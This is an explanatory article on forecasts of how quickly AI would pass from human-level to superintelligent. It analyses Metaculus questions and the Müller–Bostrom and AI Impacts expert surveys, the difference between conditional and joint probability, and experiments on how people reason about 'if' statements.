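# Takeoff forecasts that start the clock at human-level AI

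## How a takeoff question with a starting event works

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, or to sharply faster technological progress. A fast takeoff is a short one. There are no past takeoffs to study, so researchers and forecasting websites ask people for their judgement. Most of their questions assume that human-level AI has arrived and measure time from that point.

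One such question is on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and are scored for accuracy. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asks how many months will pass between the creation of a "weak" AGI and the creation of the first superintelligent AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level ability. The weak kind on Metaculus is a single system that passes a fixed list of four tests. Creating a weak AGI is the starting event, creating superintelligent AI is the end event, and forecasters estimate the gap between them. The median forecast on Metaculus in 2026 was 28.1 months.

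Superintelligence generally means AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, but each question defines it differently. Metaculus sets an extreme standard. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) reproduces its definition, which requires the AI to match or beat the best people at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sport, serving food and making Nobel-level discoveries. The AI may design other machines to do some of these tasks, and it has a week to learn any it cannot yet do.

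The main expert surveys start the clock at high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, chose this new term because phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" might tie their questionnaire to a particular camp. They defined HLMI as AI that performs at least as well as a "typical human" in most professions, though one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give HLMI a stricter definition, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

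The definition of the starting event changes the answer even when the expected course of events is the same. Suppose machines match typical people in most professions in 2032, beat human workers at every task in 2036 and become superintelligent in 2038. The gap is six years from the first milestone, which is HLMI as Müller and Bostrom define it, but two years from the second, which is HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it.

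### Why the clock starts at arrival

When human-level AI will arrive and how fast things will go afterwards are separate questions. Much of the interest in the second comes from an idea that Müller and Bostrom summarise and call an intelligence explosion. If people can build a roughly human-level intelligence, it could build a higher one, which could build a higher one still, perhaps at an accelerating rate. Someone can accept or reject this idea whether they expect AGI next year or in fifty years.

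Question writers ask separately about when the starting event will happen and how fast takeoff will follow. Müller and Bostrom asked for the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in one item and for the speed of what follows in the next. On Metaculus, Anthony (2020) opened a page for the date, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, almost two years before casens added the question about the gap that follows.

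Some notation makes the split exact. Let T₀ be the date of the starting event and T₁ the date of the end event. The gap is

G = T₁ − T₀.

If the start never comes, T₀ is infinite and there is no gap to measure. If the start comes and the end never follows, the gap itself is infinite. A takeoff question of this kind asks for

P(G ≤ g | T₀ < ∞),

the probability that the gap is no longer than some length g, given that the start occurs. The upright bar stands for "given". This is a conditional probability, and people easily confuse it with a joint probability, the chance that two things both happen. The philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the relation between them in *Truth and Probability*, an essay of 1926: a consistent person's degree of belief in "p and q" equals their degree of belief in p, multiplied by their degree of belief in q given p. Here p is "AGI arrives" and q is "superintelligence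 follows within g".

Three invented respondents show how much the two kinds of probability can differ. To keep the arithmetic short, the example allows only three outcomes: AGI arrives on January 1, 2032, on January 1, 2040, or never.

| | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2040 | Never | Gap of 2 years or less, given AGI | Gap of 10 years or less, given AGI | Both events by January 1, 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
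| Ana | 30% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 90% | 20% | 60% | 4% |
| Carla | 80% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 24% |

The last column is a joint probability. For Ana, an arrival in 2032 leaves ten years before the deadline and an arrival in 2040 leaves two, so the sum is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.24. Ben's sum is 0.04. Ana and Ben agree about takeoff and differ only on whether AGI will come, but a pollster who asked only for the chance of superintelligence by 2042 would conclude that Ana believes in fast takeoff and Ben does not. The pollster would also group Ana with Carla, since both give 24%, though Carla thinks a gap of ten years or less is half as likely as Ana does. One reason Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives for asking conditional questions is that two forecasters can agree on the chance of each event and still have very different models of how the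 events are related.

A takeoff forecast can still depend on when AGI is expected to arrive. In the table, Ana's view of the gap is the same for both arrival dates. Suppose instead that she expects a later AGI to take off faster, say because it will have more computing hardware to use, and gives a gap of ten years or less a 40% chance after an arrival in 2032 and an 80% chance after one in 2040. She thinks the two dates are equally likely, so her answer to the takeoff question is still the average, 60%. If 2032 then passes without AGI, her answer rises to 80%, even though she has learned nothing about takeoff. A conditional forecast averages over all the ways and times the starting event might occur, so it can change when their probabilities change.

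Ramsey added a caution that applies to every question of this kind. The degree to which someone believes p given q, he wrote, is not the degree to which they would believe p if they became certain of q, because learning q "might for psychological reasons profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs". He did think that a consistent person who observes q should adopt exactly the belief they had held conditional on q, but people may fall short of that standard. Answers might also change because anyone who sees AGI arrive will learn other things too, such as who built it, by what method, and how much computing power it needs. A survey answer from 2023 about the two years after HLMI is thus a poor guide to what the same researcher would say in the first week after HLMI arrived.

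A conditional probability is usually defined as the joint probability of the starting event and the outcome, divided by the probability of the starting event. For a respondent who is certain that the starting event will never happen, the divisor is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. Müller and Bostrom let people tick "never" when asked for the date of HLMI, then told everyone in the next item to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". Respondents who had ticked "never" with complete certainty could not derive an answer from their own beliefs. They could only imagine a world unlike the one they expected and answer for that world.

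### Two ways to ask for the same curve

A person's view of the gap is a curve that shows, for each length of time, the probability that the gap is no longer than that. A survey can collect only a few points on this curve. Respondents can give probabilities for set lengths of time (fixed-interval elicitation) or lengths of time for set probabilities (fixed-probability elicitation). Grace and colleagues call these the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings. In the first, they usually ask for the probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and in the second, they ask for the times at which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

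Müller and Bostrom used both formats in one questionnaire. They fixed the probabilities when asking about the date of HLMI, so respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. They fixed the intervals when asking about the gap between HLMI and superintelligence, so respondents estimated how likely superintelligence was within 2 years of HLMI and within 30.

Suppose Ana answers about the gap in both formats. Given AGI, her curve passes through these points:

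| Gap no longer than | Probability | Format that asks for this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | Fixed probability |
| 2 years | 20% | Fixed interval |
| 7 years | 50% | Fixed probability |
| 10 years | 60% | Fixed interval |
| 30 years | 85% | Fixed interval |
| 45 years | 90% | Fixed probability |

She answers a fixed-interval question about 2, 10 and 30 years with 20%, 60% and 85%. She answers a fixed-probability question about 10%, 50% and 90% with 1, 7 and 45 years. The two sets of answers are coherent because one rising curve runs through all six points. An answer of 12 years for the 50% point would have contradicted the 60% chance she gave to a gap of ten years or less.

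Logically, then, the format should make no difference. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey in the same series, makes this point but adds that respondents did not treat the two formats as equivalent. Ramsey thought this kind of inconsistency absurd, because a person's choices would then depend "on the precise form in which the options were offered". The inconsistency is also hard to detect in any one person, because Grace and colleagues gave each participant only one format to avoid confusion. A difference can show up only between the two groups, after the researchers have fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points.

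The formats also handle "never" differently. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence will never follow AGI. In the fixed-interval format, she can give probabilities that level off at 60%. But if she is asked for the time by which she would be 90% sure that superintelligence had arrived, she has to make one up or skip the question, unless the form lets her answer "never".

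Forecasting sites can ask for more or fewer than three points. For casens's question, Metaculus takes a full distribution, on a scale from less than 0.033 months (about a day) to more than 600 months (fifty years). Readers can use that distribution to answer a question in either format. Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts, has a market with a single fixed interval, in which traders bet on whether six months or fewer will pass between AGI and superintelligence. Metaculus also has a series of questions headed "Five years after AGI", on topics including US employment, economic growth and human extinction. These fix the interval too but have no end event, so forecasters describe the world when the five years are up.

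### If the start never comes

In a survey, the answer to such a question remains hypothetical, and no score or payment depends on it.

The Metaculus question from casens accepts forecasts until January 1, 2150, and is scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2200. A question resolves when the site declares the answer under the question's written rules, called its resolution criteria. Scheduled dates are often only approximate, according to Metaculus, and its general rules provide two ways to close a question without an answer. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too uncertain to settle it. They annul it when the facts are clear but a key assumption has failed, such as a condition that did not come true. Nobody receives a score in either case. If there is no weak AGI by 2200, annulment seems the natural outcome.

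Metaculus also has a built-in format for conditional questions. A "parent" question supplies the condition and a "child" question supplies the outcome, and forecasters answer the child twice, once for each way the parent might turn out. In the site's example, the parent is whether it rains today and the child is whether it rains tomorrow. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the forecasts for "if it does not rain today" and later scores only the others. The parent must be a yes-or-no question, though Metaculus now allows the child to be a quantity such as a number of months. A parent like "AGI by 2030" would settle the condition by a known date, whereas the question from casens is a standalone question with its condition in the title and no deadline before the next century.

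Conditional bets work by refund. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if superintelligence follows AGI within ten years and returns the buyer's money if AGI never arrives. The buyer's expected profit is

P(start) × ($100 × P(G ≤ 10 years | start) − price).

This comes to zero at a price of $60 for both Ana and Ben, although Ben gives AGI only a 10% chance. The refund keeps their disagreement about arrival from affecting the price. Without the refund, the fair price would reflect the joint probability of an arrival and a short gap, so the ticket would be worth $36 to Ana and $6 to Ben. On Manifold, the refund is an "N/A" resolution, which reverses the earlier trades.

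Because of the refund, people who doubt that the starting event will happen have little reason to trade, or even to think hard about the question. At a price of $50, Ana expects to make $6 on the ticket, while Ben expects to make $1 because he thinks the bet will almost certainly be called off. The price will therefore mostly reflect the views of people who expect the event to happen. The contract also needs a deadline, because no one can observe that AGI will never arrive, and the money would stay locked up in the meantime.

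An unclear starting event can cause problems for a bet even when the bettors care only about the end date. In January 2025 Grilo offered to pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if the Metaculus superintelligence question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and to collect the same sum if it did not resolve. Grilo meant the offer as a bet on the date of superintelligence. A year later a commenter, fergusq, pointed out that the question measures a duration from weak AGI. If nobody can say when weak AGI arrived, Metaculus may be unable to resolve the question even if a superintelligence clearly exists. Grilo replied that neither side would pay after an ambiguous resolution, which lowers the expected value of the bet for both. But if the administrators were still arguing at the end of 2028 and had left the question open, Grilo would collect the money under the terms as written.

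Disputes like this over whether the starting event has happened are one of three recurring problems in real takeoff questions. The second is that the event may be hidden, since a laboratory can build a system without announcing it. The clock in casens's question would then be running, because weak AGI need only be "created", but Anthony's question about the date would still require a public announcement. The third is that the event may arguably have happened already. When the six-month market opened on Manifold, a third of respondents to the site's own poll said that weak AGI already existed.

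## Expert surveys that say "assume human-level AI exists"

Researchers who run these surveys define human-level AI, tell respondents to assume it exists, and ask what happens next. This avoids the disputes on forecasting sites over whether it has arrived. But respondents may still picture human-level AI differently, in which case their forecasts start from different points.

The main figures come from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 questionnaire and from three surveys that AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compile the AI Impacts results.

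### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups with different attitudes to AI, and received 170 responses. Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI were mostly theorists, and many were critical of large claims about progress. Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012 mostly did technical work and wanted the field to return to the goal of general intelligence. Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence must be published researchers. The TOP100 group consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often based in the US.

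| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
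| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI in terms of "most human professions", and later thought they should have explained "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions in which most people work. Machines that could drive, farm, cook and sell could do the jobs of a large share of the world's workers but would cover very few professions.

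Respondents first ticked the research approaches that might lead to HLMI, a question Müller and Bostrom included to get them thinking about what HLMI would require. They then estimated when HLMI would arrive. In the takeoff question that followed, they estimated how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, some machine intelligence "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They chose each probability from a menu that rose from 0% in one-point steps. For the arrival date, they had instead given years for fixed probabilities, so the questionnaire offers no way to compare the two formats on the same quantity.

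The median answer for two years was 10% and the mean was 19%, because a minority gave much higher figures. For thirty years the median was 75% and the mean was 62%, because a minority gave much lower ones. The experts disagreed widely. The standard deviation at thirty years was 35 percentage points, and the maximum possible is about 50, which would require half the respondents to answer 0% and the other half 100%.

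The 75% also depends heavily on who took part. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the responses, and their median was 90%. No other group had a median above 60%. According to the abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the most cited researchers gave this a 50% chance. Response rates widened the imbalance, ranging from 65% at the AGI conferences, where people knew Müller and Bostrom as organisers and hosts, to 10% in the Greek association.

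The AGI group expected both the earliest HLMI and the fastest takeoff. A conditional question separates those two beliefs in principle, but people who are confident about AI may simply be confident about both. The policy-relevant question is whether an early arrival would itself make takeoff faster or slower, and answering it requires a different comparison from one between enthusiasts and sceptics.

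Some of the people who answered the takeoff item doubted its premise. When asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 of them (16.5%) ticked "never", and seven also ticked it for 50%. On the list of research approaches, 17.8% chose the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their average dates but counted everyone's takeoff answers equally. They report the takeoff answers only by group and overall, so readers can't tell whether the doubters answered differently from the rest.

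Other doubters did not take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused, replying that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Dreyfus could have rejected HLMI and still answered a conditional question about what would follow from it, but he saw the questionnaire as biased. To check for this kind of selection, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and obtained three more answers. Those answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three were too few to settle much, and Müller and Bostrom compared only the dates.

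The paper concludes that, according to the experts, "superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades". This is a claim about a joint probability, which the experts were not asked to estimate. Treated as one person's beliefs, the median answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it. Multiplying these gives a 37.5% chance of both by 2070. Adding the cases where HLMI comes after 2040 and the gap is shorter could bring the total to around one half, which is weaker than "likely". Müller and Bostrom add that they wanted to gauge perceptions, and that readers should not treat the results as well-founded predictions.

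### The AI Impacts items

AI Impacts surveyed a more uniform population: researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it added four venues, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held much the same opinions as authors from the original two.

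These surveys use the stricter definition of HLMI, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption.

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains three items on an "intelligence explosion". Two of them begin with an instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point.

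In the speed-up item, respondents estimate how likely it is that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase", for example by a factor of ten, "as a result of machine intelligence". They give one probability for the first two years after HLMI and another for the first thirty.

The superintelligence item has the same two intervals. Its end event is machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", explained in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". AI no more skilled than people would therefore qualify if it cost a thousandth as much.

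For the argument item, respondents read a short argument and rate how likely it is to be "broadly correct", choosing one of five bands from "quite unlikely (0–20%)" to "quite likely (81–100%)". The argument starts with AI systems doing "nearly all research and development". Improvements in AI would then speed up technology in general, including AI itself. In less than five years, this process "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", or more than ten times as fast.

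| Item | Clock starts at | Interval | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | HLMI | 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Speed-up | HLMI | 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Superintelligence | HLMI | 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Superintelligence | HLMI | 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Argument | AI doing nearly all research | Under 5 years | About even | About even | About even |

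In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 23% of respondents called the argument quite unlikely to be correct, 24% unlikely, 24% about even (a 41% to 60% chance), 20% likely and 9% quite likely. The median answer was "about even", although only 24% chose it, because responses were spread almost evenly across the first four options. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, 26% chose "likely" and 26% chose "unlikely".

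The AI Impacts thirty-year figures for superintelligence are lower than the 75% that Müller and Bostrom reported, although the AI Impacts clock starts later. If the end event were the same, a later start should make a short gap more likely because less progress would remain. But Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that surpasses every human in most professions, while AI Impacts asked about AI that is vastly better than humans in all of them. The respondents also differ. The TOP100 and the Greek association are the closest match to the published researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, and their medians of 50% and 55% are close to the AI Impacts figures. Most of the apparent disagreement probably comes from the respondents at the AGI conferences.

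### Whether the answers cohere

In 2023 each participant received only one of the three items. There were 298 answers on the speed-up, 282 on superintelligence and 299 on the argument. The answers therefore can't show whether individuals contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the items at random, so the three groups should hold similar views, and it is reasonable to ask whether one typical person could give all the median answers.

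The speed-up and superintelligence items are the easiest pair to compare because they cover the same intervals after human-level AI. Research is a profession, so AI vastly better or vastly cheaper than people at every profession would probably make technology advance much faster. The speed-up should therefore be at least as likely as superintelligence over any interval. The medians are consistent with this, at 20% for the speed-up and 10% for superintelligence within two years, and 80% and 60% within thirty.

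The thirty-year answers are still a little odd. Together they imply at least a 20% chance that technological progress has become dramatically faster but AI is still not vastly better or cheaper than people at all professions. If progress sped up tenfold ten years after HLMI, the next twenty years would bring two centuries' worth of progress at the old rate. It would be strange for AI itself to improve so little in that time, given that it could already do every task better and more cheaply than people when HLMI arrived. The combination could make sense if the speed-up came near the end of the thirty years, or if some professions leave little room for improvement.

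The argument item is harder to fit with the two speed-up answers. If its clock also started at HLMI, the typical respondent would give a tenfold speed-up a 20% chance within two years, about 50% within five and 80% within thirty. Those numbers do not contradict each other, since they rise with time, but the probability would climb 30 points in three years and then take another twenty-five years to climb 30 more. A straight line between the two speed-up answers gives only 26% at five years.

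A simpler reading is that respondents to the argument item were answering a different question. The argument is that a feedback loop "could" have this effect, and a person may find that broadly correct without thinking the effect likely. Someone might also expect a tenfold speed-up for other reasons and reject this argument for it.

The argument also starts the clock when AI does nearly all research and development, while the speed-up item starts it at HLMI. The first could come years before the second, because HLMI in these surveys must be able to do every task, including physical work such as wiring a house. A respondent might expect AI to take over research in 2035, technology to be advancing ten times faster by 2038, and HLMI to arrive in 2040. She believes in a very fast takeoff and would rate the argument as quite likely to be correct. But if she received the speed-up item, she might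 look like a sceptic, giving a low probability to a dramatic increase in the two years after HLMI because she expects the increase to have happened already.

Grace and colleagues blur this difference. They introduce the argument item as a question about what happens after HLMI, and in one chart caption they describe it as a speed-up within five years of HLMI. Some respondents may have read it that way too, because the definition of HLMI appears at the top of that part of the questionnaire. Others presumably went by the argument's wording, which has no mention of HLMI. The "about even" result mixes the two readings in unknown proportions, so plotting it as a third point on the same curve would be a mistake.

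### Every task or every occupation

HLMI itself poses a bigger difficulty. AI Impacts asked some participants when HLMI would be feasible and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. The FAOL question included the same exemption for advantages of being human and the same instruction to think about feasibility.

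| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Respondents forecast FAOL much later than HLMI. Yet if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The 50% dates were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and 104 years apart in the 2022 survey. The gap was far smaller at the 10% mark, at ten years in 2023. Both groups thus saw some chance of an early date, and the FAOL group differed mainly in giving more weight to long delays. The furthest dates also depend on extrapolation, since half the respondents gave probabilities for no more than 50 years ahead and the later probabilities come from a fitted curve.

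Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap", but they mention several differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI group had to assume that human science would continue "without major negative disruption". This would explain the gap only if researchers expected wars or disasters to delay automation by many decades and noticed that the FAOL questions lacked the assumption. It seems unlikely that many did either.

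The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They were then asked to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most common category was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI questions did not include a list of occupations.

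Respondents may also have understood a "task" as something small and well specified, and an occupation as involving physical skill, responsibility and vague goals. The dates for individual milestones fit this reading. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was earlier than the 50% dates for automating the occupation of AI researcher and for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Yet HLMI should cover everything an AI researcher does. These results aren't strict contradictions, because different people answered the questions and an unsolved problem might be one that no human could solve. But people who had every task in mind would be unlikely to put HLMI before both milestones.

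Finally, some of the FAOL group may have estimated when human workers would actually be replaced, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. The phrase "full automation of labor" makes that mistake more likely than "high-level machine intelligence" does. All of these explanations could contribute to the difference of about 70 years.

Analysts can pool the two sets of answers into a single date, but this hides how far apart they are. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives a combined estimate of 2073, which is about 25 years after one group's date and more than 40 years before the other's.

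The superintelligence item is hard to interpret as a takeoff forecast because it defines the starting event by tasks and the end event by professions. Suppose two respondents agree completely about the future, including that AI vastly better than people at all professions will arrive in 2120. One who thinks of HLMI as the milestone of 2047 sees a gap of 73 years and should give a low probability of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, while one who thinks of it as the milestone of 2116 sees a gap of four years and should give a high probability. The 60% median could come from researchers who roughly agree on the gap or from a mixture of people who start the clock at different milestones, and the takeoff answers don't distinguish these cases.

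There is some sign of a mixture. The median respondent gives a 60% chance that AI will be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. Yet the median date for FAOL, which seems an easier milestone, is about 70 years after the median date for HLMI. A difference between two median dates is not the same as a median gap, and the 60% leaves room for gaps of more than thirty years, so one person could just about hold both views. But that person would have to think that machines might do every task better and more cheaply than people for decades without being able to do every job, which makes little sense under the survey's own definition of HLMI.

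### Why the takeoff answers stayed put

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, but the takeoff medians did not change. In the previous six years, the HLMI date had moved by only one year, while the thirty-year median for superintelligence had risen from 50% to 60%. Grace and colleagues offer no reason for these results.

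The most favourable explanation is that the conditional questions successfully separated researchers' views about takeoff from their views about when HLMI would arrive. Researchers expected HLMI sooner because of AI news in 2023, but they learned little from it about what would happen afterwards, so they changed only their HLMI forecasts. On this view, the implied date of superintelligence moved about 13 years earlier along with HLMI, even though nobody changed their mind about takeoff.

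The items may also be too coarse to detect a modest change. People tend to answer in round numbers, and every median in the series is a multiple of ten. If a tenth of respondents moved from 10% to 20%, the median could easily stay the same. With fewer than 300 answers to each item in 2023, chance could also shift a median by around five points in either direction, enough to hide a real change of that size. The share of respondents who chose "likely" or "quite likely" on the argument item fell from 33% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, but that is within the range of chance too.

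A less flattering explanation is that many respondents had no worked-out view of takeoff and fell back on stock answers, giving a low number for "soon after" and a fairly high one for "eventually". Only 7.6% said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and Grace and colleagues estimated that a typical participant needed 16 minutes for the whole survey. The two-year medians support this suspicion. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of AI that matches typical people in most professions, and AI Impacts' respondents gave the same 10% starting from AI that beats people at every task. The second starting point is far more advanced, so a careful forecaster who compared the two would normally expect a shorter wait after it.

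That last comparison is between different people and slightly different end events, so it is suggestive at best. Still, it makes the stability of the medians less reassuring. If the answers hardly change when the starting event changes, they may hardly change in response to evidence about AI either. It would be useful to check whether researchers who expect HLMI early give different takeoff probabilities from those who expect it late. The anonymised answers that AI Impacts has published make this possible, because respondents who received the HLMI date question also received one of the three takeoff items.

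### Surveys after 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In its October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the series, describes the results as "coming soon" and says the questions have stayed almost identical from year to year. A fourth set of takeoff medians would therefore be directly comparable with the first three. A 2019 follow-up by Baobao Zhang and colleagues is less useful for this purpose because they changed the definition of HLMI.

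Several newer surveys of when human-level AI will arrive also differ in what they count as the starting event. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median date of 2030 from forecasters who took part in a survey the year before, and describes HLMI as AI that is better than humans "at every cognitive task". That definition leaves out the physical work that may explain some of the late dates for FAOL. The respondents had also chosen to forecast AI progress, so the difference from 2047 has more than one cause. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the year's questions as those who expected it later, which gives little reason to trust either group's start date over the other's.

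The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that included a much narrower milestone. Respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Success on these tasks is easier to check than HLMI, but it covers only one kind of work, so a takeoff forecast that started the clock there would measure a different period.

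Other recent work covers opinions about self-improving AI without estimating how long takeoff would last. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That preference is compatible with almost any view of takeoff length.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer to the subject of the argument item. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more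 sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage for either group, but the interviews suggest that surveys of academic conference authors and company staff could produce quite different takeoff medians, much as the AGI conferences and the TOP100 did in 2012–13.

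## Experiments on how people answer from an assumption they doubt

A respondent to a takeoff question should suppose that HLMI arrives, set aside any doubt that it will, and judge only what would follow. Psychologists have studied how well people do this, using questions about playing cards, dice, elections and football boots rather than AI. Their results suggest how takeoff answers could go wrong, but don't show how often AI researchers make the same mistakes.

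### Answering for both events together

Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, told people how many cards of each kind were in a pack and asked how likely it was that an "if" statement about one card was true. López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *The probability of conditionals*, a review of this research, describe a pack with 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds, and the statement "If the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it". One of the five yellow cards has a circle, so the conditional probability is 20%. The joint probability, that a card is yellow and has a circle, is 1 in 37, or about 3%. Across three experiments, half the participants used the conditional probability and most of the rest used the joint probability.

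Suppose an AI researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, and that a fast takeoff has a 30% chance if it does. Her answer to a takeoff question that assumes HLMI has arrived should be 30%. If she gives the joint probability instead, she will answer 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, and her answer will never exceed 50%, however long the question allows for takeoff.

The size of this error depends on how much the respondent doubts that HLMI will ever arrive. A respondent who gives HLMI a 95% chance would answer 28.5% instead of 30%, but one who gives it a 10% chance would answer 3%. Expecting HLMI late doesn't increase the error, because the surveys set no deadline for its arrival. Only 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI. Those who named a year gave HLMI at least a 90% chance of arriving, so even if they all answered with joint probabilities, they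 would have understated their views by a tenth at most. The mistake could therefore badly distort doubters' answers without moving the median much.

The share of people who make it varies a lot between experiments. In a 2004 study included in a review by López-Astorga and colleagues, Girotto and Johnson-Laird described three cards (a 3, a 6 and an 8) from which Paolo draws two, and asked people to judge the statement "If Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3". Its conditional probability is 1/2 and the joint probability is 1/3. In *Understanding Conditionals in the East* (2018), Nakamura, Shao and colleagues repeated an experiment that Politzer and colleagues had run in France, this time with Chinese and Japanese students. It used seven chips. Four were square, and three of those were black. For "If the chip is square, then it is black", the conditional probability is 3/4 and the joint probability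 is 3/7.

| Experiment | Gave the conditional probability | Gave the joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, packs of cards | About half | Most of the rest |
| Girotto and Johnson-Laird, three cards | 42% | 50% |
| Politzer and colleagues, chips, France | 69% | 14% |
| Nakamura and colleagues, chips, China | 51% | 22% |
| Nakamura and colleagues, chips, Japan | 62% | 24% |

Nakamura and colleagues turned the statement into a bet and asked for the chance of winning it. Only 37% of the Chinese students and 36% of the Japanese students gave the conditional probability. Many instead gave 3/7, which is a reasonable answer to the question as worded, since nobody wins if the chip is round and the bet is called off. But a trader who reasons this way in a takeoff market that refunds called-off bets would offer too low a price.

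In a dice experiment by Fugard and colleagues, the share of answers that matched the conditional probability rose with practice, from about 40% at the start to about 80% by the end. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey got no such practice, since each was given a single takeoff item.

Takeoff surveys differ from the card experiments in wording and subject matter, and both differences are reasons to expect fewer joint answers. The experimenters asked how likely a whole "if" statement was, whereas the surveys state the assumption first and then ask about the outcome. Girotto and Johnson-Laird noticed that people thinking aloud about the first kind of question tended to turn it into the second kind and then look for the conditional probability. As for subject matter, Over and colleagues (2007) used causal statements, such as one that sales of Adidas football boots will rise if more stars wear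 them. Participants divided 100% among the four possible combinations of events, and the researchers calculated each person's conditional probability from those figures. People's ratings of the "if" statements followed the conditional probabilities, and the researchers found no reliable group who gave joint ones. Evans, Handley and colleagues, in *Understanding causal conditionals*, tested 160 students with everyday causal statements and also found no sign of a group who read "if" as "and".

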